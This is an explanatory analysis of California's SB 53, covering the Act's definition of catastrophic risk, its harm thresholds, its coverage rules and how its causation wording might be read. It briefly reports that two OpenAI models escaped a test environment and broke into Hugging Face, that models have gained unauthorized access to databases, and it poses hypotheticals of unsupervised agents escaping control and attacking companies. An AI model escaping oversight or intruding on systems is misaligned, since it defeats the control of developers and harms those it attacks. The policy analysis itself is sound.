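# Catastrophic risk under California's SB 53: what the definition covers and what developers must assess

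## The Act, the developers it covers and the full definition

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53, is a California statute on the safety of the AI models that take the most computation to train. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies that build these models must publish basic facts about them, report certain serious incidents to the state, and not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns. The largest companies must also publish and follow a document explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk".

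SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk," and most of the Act's duties depend on that definition. It applies when a large company writes its safety document, tests a new model against that document, or sends the state a summary of its internal assessments. SB 53 does not require developers to assess harms outside the definition, though those harms may be grave and other laws may cover them.

### How the Act came about

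In 2024 the Legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to run safety tests, undergo annual outside audits and keep the ability to shut a model down promptly (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Critics objected to the shutdown rule, to new liability for harms that AI causes, and to a requirement that cloud computing firms check who their customers are (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and convened a group of researchers to propose an alternative.

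In June 2025, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, whose motto was "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026) how SB 53 applies this idea. The state lets companies design their own risk practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the means to check it. Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In July he rebuilt it around the group's recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

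Opponents then got the bill narrowed considerably. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025) lists many changes, several of which affect who and what the Act covers. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded models below the computing threshold. They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", which probably explains why the final definition combines an amount of harm with a list of things a model might do. They also added exemptions, including the one for publicly available information. Newsom signed the amended bill on 29 September 2025.

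### Who and what the Act covers

The definitions are nested. The broadest is "foundation model", which means an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to many distinct tasks. The term covers the models behind general chatbots but would not cover a program that only reads chest X-rays.

A frontier model is a foundation model whose training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, an operation being a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. The count includes the original training run and whatever the developer does to the model afterwards, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). So take a developer that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on later training:

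8 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 12 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

The model is a frontier model, although neither training stage alone would have made it one. If the later training had used only 2 × 10^25 operations, the total would have been exactly 10^26 and the model would not have qualified, because the total must be greater than 10^26.

A frontier developer is a person (which legally includes a company) who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Because intention counts, a company can be a frontier developer from the first day of a large training run. The developer must itself use or intend to use that much computing power, which seems to exclude firms that build on other people's models. For example, a start-up might download a model that took its maker 8 × 10^25 operations to train and add 4 × 10^25 of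 its own. The start-up's product may or may not be a frontier model, since the text is unclear on whether the two companies' computing adds up. But the start-up has used less than 10^26 operations itself, so on a plain reading it is not a frontier developer. A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, lists "frontier model" among the ambiguities in new AI laws that state officials should resolve.

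A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, including parents and subsidiaries. A laboratory that earned $150 million would count as large if its parent earned another $400 million. Only large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of it. A smaller frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and report incidents, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

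The computing threshold is a rough proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins wrote in October 2025 that, by outside estimates, only a few models had crossed it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. The latest models from China's DeepSeek had not, although testing by a US government centre had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models. More efficient training could also put more capable models under the threshold. The Legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be needed. For now, a model below 10^26 operations cannot give rise to catastrophic risk under the main definition, however capable it is.

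### The definition as a whole

The definition is in section 22757.11(c) of the Business and Professions Code; AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. Broken into its parts, it comes to this:

1. There is a risk that is both "foreseeable and material".
2. The risk comes from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.
3. That activity "will materially contribute" to the harm.
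4. The harm is large enough: either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to property, or loss of it, comes to more than $1 billion. Under section 22757.16, a fall in the value of equity, such as a company's shares, does not count.
5. The harm arises from a single incident.
6. In that incident a frontier model does at least one of these things (the listed conduct, for short):
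   - it gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
   - it acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", and the act is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it;
   - it evades the control of its developer or its user.
7. No exclusion applies. The Act excludes risk from information that the public can already get, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model. It excludes risk from lawful activity of the federal government. And it excludes risk from harm that a frontier model caused in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute.

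Every part of the definition must be met at once, though any one of the three listed kinds of conduct is enough. A chatbot whose bad advice on drug doses could kill 200 patients in different towns over a year would cause well over 50 deaths, but it does none of the listed things, and 200 separate poisonings are hardly a single incident. A model that could coach someone through making a crude chemical weapon does engage in listed conduct, but if the weapon could injure 30 people at most, the harm is too small. Even if a developer foresaw either outcome in detail, it would have no catastrophic risk to assess.

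A catastrophic risk can exist under the definition even if nobody has been hurt. If the harm does happen, the event is a "critical safety incident", which the Act defines separately, and the developer must report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

A risk can meet the definition even if no one outside the company has access to the model. The definition covers development, storage and use as well as deployment, so it includes risks from a model that is still in testing, one whose stored parameters a thief might copy, or one that staff use every day to write code. The Act uses "deploy" only for making a model available to third parties, and giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count.

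The Legislature defined "property" (tangible or intangible) and "affiliate", but left "foreseeable", "material", "serious injury", "incident", "expert-level" and "cyberattack" to their ordinary meaning and, eventually, to interpretation by the courts. It also instructed courts to construe the Act liberally to carry out its purposes, which may favor coverage in close cases. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so private plaintiffs cannot use a penalty suit to argue for a broader reading.

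### A second, wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 also added a chapter to the Labor Code to protect employees who report dangers, and that chapter has its own definition of catastrophic risk. The text of section 1107, which FindLaw publishes as current on 1 January 2026, matches the main definition almost word for word, with the same harm threshold, listed conduct and exclusions. But it uses "foundation model" instead of "frontier model" throughout, so the 10^26 threshold does not limit which models can be the source of the danger.

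The employer must still be a frontier developer. Suppose it also makes a small model, trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, and a member of its safety staff has reasonable cause to believe that this model creates a specific and substantial danger of a mass-casualty weapon attack. The company does not have to cover the model in its published framework, but it must not punish the employee for telling the Attorney General about the danger. This chapter protects only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law still protects everyone else on its own terms.

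### Who can change the definition, and where it stands

Lawmakers expected parts of the Act to become outdated, so they required the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of the three terms that determine coverage: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department took public comments for its first review until June 2026. Among other things, it must consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the Act will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The department can only advise. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power.

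The definition of catastrophic risk is not among those under review. Its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and its list of conduct will stay the same unless the Legislature changes them on its own initiative.

As of early December 2026, the definition appears unchanged since Newsom signed it. In its 2026 session the Legislature passed two related laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as setting up a state-recognised system of AI auditing. As Moses points out, neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

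In August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the Act to models still in training or evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In July two of the company's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without triggering the Act's disclosure rules. In September Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which called for advice on several changes to the state's AI safety laws. One was a broader definition of critical safety incident that would include loss-of-control events of the kind OpenAI had disclosed.

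The advice came in November. The Governor of California's release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists proposals for state-set safety standards, emergency shutdown orders, wider incident reporting and a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. None of these headline proposals would change the definition of catastrophic risk, but a broader definition of incidents would make that definition matter less, because developers would have to report some events that cause no catastrophic harm. On 1 December Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report and that he hoped they would pass within months, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026).

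No court appears to have blocked SB 53. The prominent lawsuits of 2026 concerned other statutes. In March, Elon Musk's xAI failed to stop California enforcing a law on summaries of training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported in April that a court had put Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems on hold.

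The more serious threat to SB 53 comes from the federal government. President Trump signed an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and California has the most such rules to lose, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law preempts it. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, so a company no longer bound by California's definition would probably have to work with a federal one.

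## How much harm counts: more than 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident

Under the enacted text of SB 53 on AGORA, harm meets the threshold if "more than 50 people" die or suffer serious injury, or if the damage to property, or loss of it, exceeds $1 billion. The Act does not provide a way to convert between the two measures.

### The arithmetic

"More than 50" means at least 51 people, counting those killed and those seriously injured together.

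| Harm from one incident | Large enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries | Yes | 55 people |
| 50 deaths | No | One person short |
| 51 serious injuries, no deaths | Yes | Nobody has to die |
| 40 deaths and $900 million in property damage | No | Short on both measures, which do not add together |
| Exactly $1 billion in property damage | No | The damage must exceed $1 billion |
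| $1.2 billion in property damage, nobody hurt | Yes | Property alone is enough |

An incident that causes 40 deaths and $900 million in damage falls below the threshold, though most people would call it worse than one with 51 serious injuries, which meets it. The Legislature joined the measures with "or" and wrote no combined test. Developers rarely face such exact figures, because they are estimating future harm as a range. If an attack could plausibly kill anywhere from 20 to 200 people, the risk includes outcomes above the threshold.

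The thresholds apply to the size of the harm if it happens, without multiplying by its probability. A 2% chance of 1,000 deaths therefore involves enough harm to count, even though the expected number of deaths is 20. A near-certainty of 40 deaths falls below the threshold. Whether a 2% chance is "material" is a separate question. The Legislature put no limit on who or where the victims are, so on the wording alone a developer's own staff count, and so do people outside California.

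Summaries of the Act often misstate the threshold. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* puts it at the death or injury of "50 or more people", which also omits the word "serious". The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, also wrote "50 or more people", and "at least $1 billion", in *California's SB 53*. Those errors shift the thresholds by only one person and one cent. Two official summaries make a bigger mistake by leaving out injuries. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in the opening of its analysis of the final text, and the Senate's final floor analysis both describe catastrophic risks as those involving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A gas attack that would kill 15 people and leave 300 with permanent lung damage would meet the Act's threshold but not the one in those two summaries.

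The Future of Privacy Forum's summary also wrongly lists the harm and the three kinds of model conduct as four alternatives, when the Act requires both the conduct and the harm. Under the summary's version, a model that escaped its user's control would seem to pose a catastrophic risk even if it threatened nobody.

### What counts as a serious injury

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told legislators that the definition was vague and lacked clear, objective thresholds, according to an Assembly floor analysis. Its complaint was mainly about how likely a harm must be, but it also applies to the wording around the 50-person and $1 billion figures, including the undefined term "serious injury".

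Other California statutes define similar terms in different ways. Section 243 of the Penal Code, on battery, defines "serious bodily injury" as a serious impairment of physical condition, such as loss of consciousness, concussion, a broken bone, a wound that needs extensive stitches or serious disfigurement. Section 6302 of the Labor Code, part of the workplace safety law, defines "serious injury or illness" mostly by treatment. It covers inpatient hospitalization for more than observation or tests, loss of a limb or an eye, and serious permanent disfigurement.

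The definition of serious injury can decide whether an incident passes the 50-person threshold. Suppose someone releases a chemical weapon in a railway station. Twenty people die and 25 spend several days in hospital. Another 10 pass out, recover in the emergency department and go home that evening. Under the Labor Code's test, the count is 20 + 25 = 45, which is too few. The Penal Code's examples include loss of consciousness, so the count becomes 20 + 25 + 10 = 55. Neither statute governs SB 53, and a court need not follow either. A developer can avoid the argument by using the Penal Code's wider list.

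An infection should be able to count as an injury under SB 53, even though the Act omits the word "illness", which the Labor Code's phrase includes. A developer might argue that this omission excludes people who survive an infection, but the Act's list of conduct includes biological weapons, which harm people by making them ill.

It is less clear whether psychological harm counts. The definition of catastrophic risk uses only "serious injury", while other parts of the Act use "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury". Courts often presume that different words in one statute mean different things, so severe mental harm might count. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent (a model that takes actions on its own) extorts thousands of people by threatening to publish intimate photographs, and 60 of them have breakdowns that need long hospital stays. On the wider reading, those 60 would meet the threshold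 of more than 50 people. The drafting history weakens this inference, though. "Serious injury" was in the bill by March 2025, before the incident-reporting sections that mention bodily and physical injury were added, so the difference may be an unintended result of drafting in stages.

### What counts as property

Property may be intangible, so the $1 billion threshold covers more than damage to buildings and machines. Money in a bank account is intangible property because it is a claim on the bank. If an agent drains $1.2 billion from customers' accounts in one theft, the customers' loss of property exceeds the threshold.

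The Act contains no method for putting a price on the loss. California courts have rules for valuing damaged goods in ordinary civil suits, and they offer some guidance, although their purpose is to fix what a defendant owes. According to the notes collected in Justia's *CACI No. 3903J. Damage to Personal Property (Economic Damage)*, the usual measure for goods that someone has wholly destroyed is their market value, and the cost of replacement is not a proper measure. Suppose a cyberattack ruins 200,000 servers that would have sold for $3,000 each but cost $6,000 each to replace:

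200,000 × $3,000 = $600 million

200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion

Market value keeps this attack under the line and replacement cost would put it over.

Lost revenue mostly doesn't count toward the $1 billion. Suppose an attack takes a payment network offline for three days without damaging any machine or record, and shops lose $1.4 billion in sales. The shops still have their goods and can sell them later, and it is hard to call sales they had not yet made lost property. The network's owner has a better claim because, according to the notes in Justia, owners can also recover when someone's interference with their goods deprives them of their use. But three days' use of a computer network is probably worth far less than $1 billion.

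Clean-up costs can be used to argue that an incident falls below the $1 billion threshold as well as above it. If a radiological weapon contaminates 2,000 homes worth $600,000 each and leaves them permanently useless, the damage is $1.2 billion. If crews can fully restore the homes for $300 million, a developer could argue that the damage is only $300 million. After a cyberattack, the cost of restoring wiped machines is reasonable evidence of the damage to them. Lawyers' fees and the costs of notifying customers and improving security do not fit the words "damage to, or loss of, property" well.

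Stolen data is the hardest case, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original behind. Whether the theft counts as property damage may depend on what made the data valuable. A drug company's secret formula is valuable because competitors do not have it, so copying it can destroy most of its value. That looks like damage to intangible property. But a retailer's list of 100 million customers' addresses is as useful to the retailer after the theft as before. The customers have been harmed in some way, but it is unclear whether they owned the data in the relevant sense or how to price it.

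### Falls in share prices

Under the equity exclusion, a fall in share prices does not count as property damage. Suppose an unsupervised agent attacks an airline and destroys systems and data worth $300 million, and the airline's shares then lose $4 billion in value. Only the $300 million counts toward the $1 billion threshold. Without the exclusion, shareholders could claim the fall as damage to their intangible property, and almost any well-publicised attack on a very large company might qualify.

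The exclusion takes the share losses out of the total but leaves everything else in. If the same attack had destroyed systems worth $1.1 billion, it would exceed the $1 billion threshold regardless of the change in share price. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the exemption as covering "risks that would result in loss of the value of equity", which makes it sound wider than it is. Theft of shares is also different from a fall in their price, because an agent that moves $1.2 billion of stock out of customers' brokerage accounts has deprived them of the shares themselves.

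Legislators excluded lost value only for equity, so it is unclear whether lost value in other assets counts. Suppose an agent steals $200 million of a cryptocurrency, and the news halves the price of the remaining coins, costing their holders $1.5 billion. One can argue that by excluding only equity, the Legislature implied that lost value in other property counts. But legislators added the exclusion to answer opponents' objections and may only have wanted to settle the most obvious case. Also, "damage to" property suggests that something has happened to the property itself.

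A California appeal court distinguished damage from lost value in a 2018 insurance case summarised by the law firm Severson & Werson. Doyle had bought $18 million of supposedly rare wine from a fraudster, who had filled the bottles with worthless wine. The court held that his property insurance did not cover the loss, because nothing had damaged the wine. The ruling is only a loose guide to SB 53, because an insurance policy is not a statute and damage to intangible property cannot be physical. But Doyle lost his money to a false pretence, which is a form of theft on the Act's list, so an unsupervised agent that took more than $1 billion from buyers in this way, in a single incident, would still meet the property measure.

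### One incident or many

The harm must arise "from a single incident", and the much stronger reading is that this limit applies to both casualties and property damage. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reads it that way. Because the words come right after the property measure, a lawyer could argue that they limit only property damage and that deaths may add up over any number of events. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) keeps the statute's order, which leaves the question open. But the statute's list of model conduct is attached to the word "incident", so if the limit did not apply to casualties, neither would the list. A chatbot's bad medical advice could then be a catastrophic risk, and the weapons item on the list would matter only for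 property damage, which makes little sense. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also read the July 2025 draft as limiting both measures. It set out both and then wrote that "such harm" must come from an incident or, as that draft allowed, from a scheme or course of conduct.

The meaning of "single incident" remains open. Suppose someone tells an AI agent to break into companies and wipe their systems, then leaves it to work alone. Over six months it hits 40 companies and destroys $30 million of property at each, or $1.2 billion in all. This could count as one incident because one agent did it all in an unbroken run from one instruction, but most people would call each of the 40 break-ins an incident, since each had its own victim and date.

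The July draft would have settled this, because it also covered a "scheme, or course of conduct". Legislators then deleted those words. Courts commonly treat such a deletion as a sign that lawmakers did not want the result the words would have produced, so the 40 break-ins probably do not add up. This is not certain, because the committee's list of changes mentions only in general terms that legislators had narrowed and refined the definitions, and the instruction to construe the Act liberally favors adding the break-ins together. If the agent had instead hidden its code in one software update that all 40 companies installed on the same night, the total harm would be the same, but it would be easy to call it a single incident.

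Suppose a model coaches a man through making a virus. He releases it once, in an airport, and over the next year it kills 4,000 people in 30 countries. The definition requires the harm to arise from a single incident but sets no deadline for it, so all 4,000 deaths count because they arise from one release.

Suppose he releases a less contagious agent twice, a month apart, and each release kills 40 people. If these are two incidents, neither is large enough. The Attorney General would have a decent argument that they are one. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help, which would usually come weeks or months before any release. This suggests that an incident can span a whole project, and both releases belong to the same one. A developer could answer that an incident can involve earlier help without having begun when the help was given, just as a car crash can involve a brake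 that a mechanic fitted badly a year before.

An agent's escape from its user's control can also affect whether the damage meets the threshold. If the agent that attacked 40 companies had first escaped, the escape would itself be a listed kind of incident, and all 40 break-ins could be said to arise from it. The same $1.2 billion of damage might therefore count if the agent had escaped but not if it was doing what its user wanted.

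The developer is the first to interpret these words, when it decides which scenarios to assess. The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. So a developer that openly treats a long campaign as many incidents probably runs little legal risk until a court decides otherwise.

### How the wording changed

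In March 2025, Senator Wiener's bill dealt only with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It used the term "critical risk" (AGORA, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, 2025). The limits for people, property and incidents all changed before Newsom signed the Act.

| Version | Dead or seriously injured | Property | Where the harm must come from |
|---|---|---|---|
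| March 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Any of four listed causes, with no limit to one incident |
| 8 July 2025 | More than 100 | As in March | A single "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" |
| Enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property of any kind, ignoring lost equity value | A single incident |

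Lowering the threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50 widened the definition. The Assembly floor analysis of the 2 September text already has the lower figure but gives no reason for the change. Most of the late amendments went in the other direction. Some developers still use far higher figures in their own safety frameworks.

The new wording, which includes "loss of" property, covers theft more clearly than "damage to rights in money" did. But "rights in money" might have helped someone who lost income promised by a contract. That person can still argue that the contract is intangible property, so this change may narrow the definition only slightly. The equity exclusion clearly narrows it.

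Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft narrowed the definition most for crimes that an agent can easily repeat. An agent that cheats 150,000 people out of $10,000 each has taken $1.5 billion. Under the July draft, a developer would have had to treat those thefts as one course of conduct. Under the Act, they are 150,000 separate incidents, each far below the $1 billion threshold, unless a court treats them as a single incident.

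## Foreseeable and material risk, and what it means to contribute materially

A harm that is large enough counts only if there is "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with a frontier model "will materially contribute" to it. That wording contains three separate tests:

- Foreseeable risk: a reasonable developer could see the danger coming.
- Material risk: the danger is significant enough to matter.
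- Material contribution: the developer's activity would play a real part in bringing the harm about.

These are ordinary meanings, because the Act defines none of the terms. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have interpreted them, and neither the Attorney General nor Cal OES appears to have published guidance on them. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asked officials to clarify several terms in the state's new AI laws, but not "material". In November 2026, advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A judge may have to consider how foreseeable AI disasters are, but the case is still pending, and private groups cannot sue for SB 53's penalties.

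### Keeping the tests apart

Summaries of the Act tend to merge the tests. Goodwin describes a risk that a developer's use of a model "could cause" the harm. "Cause" is stricter than the Act's "materially contribute". The Act's "will" does not require certainty, though the change to "could" might suggest that it does. Even a small chance of disaster is a risk that a model will contribute to one, just as a 2% chance of rain is a risk that it will rain.

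Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which legislative staff reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), described catastrophic risks as ones that "could foreseeably and materially contribute" to a mass casualty incident. Both adverbs there describe the contribution, whereas the Act also requires the risk itself to be material. A one-in-a-billion chance that a model would play a decisive part in an attack would fit Anthropic's paraphrase but would almost certainly not meet the Act's definition.

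Each of the last three situations below fails a different test.

| Situation | Foreseeable? | Material risk? | Material contribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that a model can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus, and the developer releases it without safeguards | Yes | Very probably | Yes |
| A model could greatly help an attacker in a way that no reasonable tester would have thought to look for | Not until someone finds out | Yes | Yes |
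| A developer calculates that a chain of accidents could lead its model to wipe a bank's records, at odds of one in ten billion a year | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| A group is about to release a nerve agent, and a model gives it expert advice on a step that its chemist has already finished | Yes | The attack is likely | No |

Strictly, one test is part of the other, because the risk that must be foreseeable and material is the risk of a harm to which the developer materially contributes. The nerve agent attack puts the public in great danger, but the chance that the model will have materially contributed to the deaths is close to zero, so its advice does not create a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it.

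### Foreseeable

In negligence law, "foreseeable" generally refers to what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would anticipate, whether or not the defendant did. Under that meaning, a developer could not escape the definition by declining to test its model. It also would not need to foresee details such as which company an unsupervised agent would attack, as long as it could anticipate that the agent might break into a company and destroy its records.

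A risk can be foreseeable without being probable. People foresee house fires and buy insurance against them without expecting one. A New York bill discussed below uses the phrase "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence", which would be odd if foreseeable things were always probable.

The foreseeability test probably excludes little. The Legislature's findings, which AGORA reproduces with the Act, list AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as concerns, so a developer could hardly argue that those kinds of harm were unforeseeable. More dangers also become foreseeable as evidence comes in. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that previously hypothetical risks were now documented, citing models that gained unauthorized access to outside databases. A developer might have been able to call such a break-in unforeseeable in 2024, but would struggle to do so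 now.

The foreseeability test matters most for abilities that appear unexpectedly during training. Even if the developer had no reason to anticipate an ability, its danger becomes foreseeable once the developer's staff find it.

### Material

"Material" usually means significant enough to affect a decision. The Act also uses the word in its ban on "materially false or misleading" statements and in the duty to publish "material" changes to a safety framework, but it never sets a numerical threshold.

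Securities law has the best-known test for whether an uncertain event is material. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that materiality depends on both how probable the event is and how large it would be. A California court need not follow a federal decision on what investors should know. But the approach suits SB 53 well, because a 1% chance of a catastrophe calls for a very different response than a 1% chance of a minor loss. The Legislature's findings support this approach, since they refer to developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

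The July 2025 draft would have required developers to publish how, if at all, they excluded models from their safety protocols because the models posed no "material catastrophic risks", according to the committee's analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The enacted text has no such requirement. A large developer must still describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but it need not publish the probability at which it starts to treat a risk as material.

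### Neither the only cause nor a necessary one

A material contribution does not have to be the sole cause. Almost every scenario under the Act's weapons item involves causes besides the model's help, such as a person who chooses to attack, a supplier who sells the ingredients and perhaps an official who misses the warning signs. If only a sole cause counted, the weapons item would cover almost nothing.

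A developer can also contribute by storing a model carelessly. If thieves copy the model's parameters from a poorly guarded server, remove its safeguards and use it to design a weapon, the developer may have contributed materially to the resulting attack, even if it never released the model.

It is harder to say whether the contribution must be a necessary cause, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it, but there are good reasons to think it need not be. For example, two unsupervised agents, built on models from two different companies, might attack the same bank on the same night, when either attack alone would have destroyed all $1.5 billion of its records. Neither attack was necessary for the loss, so if the Act required a necessary cause, neither company's model would have contributed to it, which is absurd.

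A closer case is one where a developer might argue that its model's help made no difference because the attacker would otherwise have got the same help from a competitor's model. The exclusion for public information counts against this argument because it covers only information that the public can get from a source "other than a foundation model". The Legislature therefore seems not to have wanted developers to excuse themselves by citing each other's models. But the exclusion deals only with information, so a developer could still make the argument about an AI agent's actions.

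Being necessary may not be enough either. A plotter who cannot read a supplier's one-line email asks a model to translate it, and without the translation he would have given up. The translation was a necessary cause of the attack, but few people would call it a material contribution. (It isn't expert-level help with a weapon, so this case would fail the definition anyway.)

### California's "substantial factor" test

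California courts have dealt with a similar problem for decades in tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence), where they use the substantial factor test. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) contains the standard jury instruction and the cases behind it. A factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. It must be more than "remote or trivial", but it need not be the only cause. An optional sentence in the instruction adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

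Several decisions fill in the details:

- In *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) and *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois* (1997), the California Supreme Court treated the test as including the "but for" rule, under which a cause is something without which the harm would not have occurred. *Rutherford* also explains that the test reaches some cases the "but for" rule handles badly, and that a force with only an "infinitesimal" or "theoretical" part in the harm does not qualify.
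- *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) concerned a driver who broke her ankles in a crash and blamed a defect in her car. If the crash was so violent that it would have broken them anyway, the defect was not a substantial factor.
- Under *Viner v. Sweet* (2003), the "but for" rule does not apply where two forces operate independently and each would have been enough to cause the harm. The two agents attacking the bank fit this exception.
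- In *Bockrath*, the court required only that a contribution be "more than negligible or theoretical" and held that even a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor.

A small contribution can satisfy the test, but the plaintiff must show that the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a cause, so an even chance is not enough.

Asbestos cases are different because doctors usually cannot tell whose fibres caused a cancer. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025) therefore lets patients prove causation through expert testimony that exposure to the defendant's asbestos was a substantial factor contributing to their risk of cancer. The Judicial Council's *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* sets out a version of the substantial factor test for criminal cases with several possible causes.

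A court might borrow this test for SB 53 because "materially contribute" is close to "contributed to the harm" in the civil instruction, and judges facing an undefined phrase often turn to settled law in the same state. Developers' lawyers also already know the test.

There are at least two reasons not to borrow tort law's "substantial factor" test. The Legislature could have used that phrase, which is familiar to California lawyers, but chose other words. The tests also serve different purposes, since a tort court decides who should pay for an injury that has already happened, whereas a developer under SB 53 decides whether to assess and report a harm that may never happen. Requiring proof that something more likely than not caused an injury makes sense before ordering a defendant to pay millions of dollars, but much less sense for an attack that nobody has attempted yet.

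If a court borrows anything, the asbestos rule is probably the best fit, because it deals with contributions to a risk.

### A worked example: from a 1% to a 1.5% chance of success

An attacker plans to release a biological weapon in a large city. The attack will kill 10,000 people if it works and nobody if it fails. His chance of success is 1% without a frontier model and 1.5% with expert-level coaching from one.

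Expected deaths without the model: 1% × 10,000 = 100

Expected deaths with the model: 1.5% × 10,000 = 150

Expected deaths added by the model: 150 − 100 = 50

The 50 extra expected deaths should not be compared with the Act's threshold of more than 50 people, because the threshold does not account for probability. A successful attack kills 10,000 people, which is well above the threshold. The remaining questions are whether the risk is material and whether the model's contribution to it is material.

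The size of the risk depends on what counts as a contribution. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of killing 10,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. If the model contributes only when the attack would have failed without it, the risk that it contributes to 10,000 deaths is 0.5%. If it can also contribute by giving important help to an attack that might have worked anyway, the risk could be as high as 1.5%. A developer can also make the increase sound small or large by describing it as half a percentage point or as a 50% rise in the attacker's chance of success. The report that inspired the Act advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds beyond what earlier technologies already posed.

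These figures assume that somebody attempts the attack, but a developer must also estimate how likely an attempt is. The table uses the stricter 0.5% figure and varies the chance of an attempt.

| Chance of an attempt in a year | Yearly chance that the model makes the difference | Expected extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 |

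Most people would call the first risk material, and many would say the same of the second. Hardly anyone would expect a company to write a safety plan for the third alone. But the Act does not set a probability at which a risk becomes material, whether per attempt, per year or over the life of the model, or provide a way to combine the chance of a harm with its size. One developer could draw the line at one in 1,000 a year and another at one in a million, and both could claim to be following the text.

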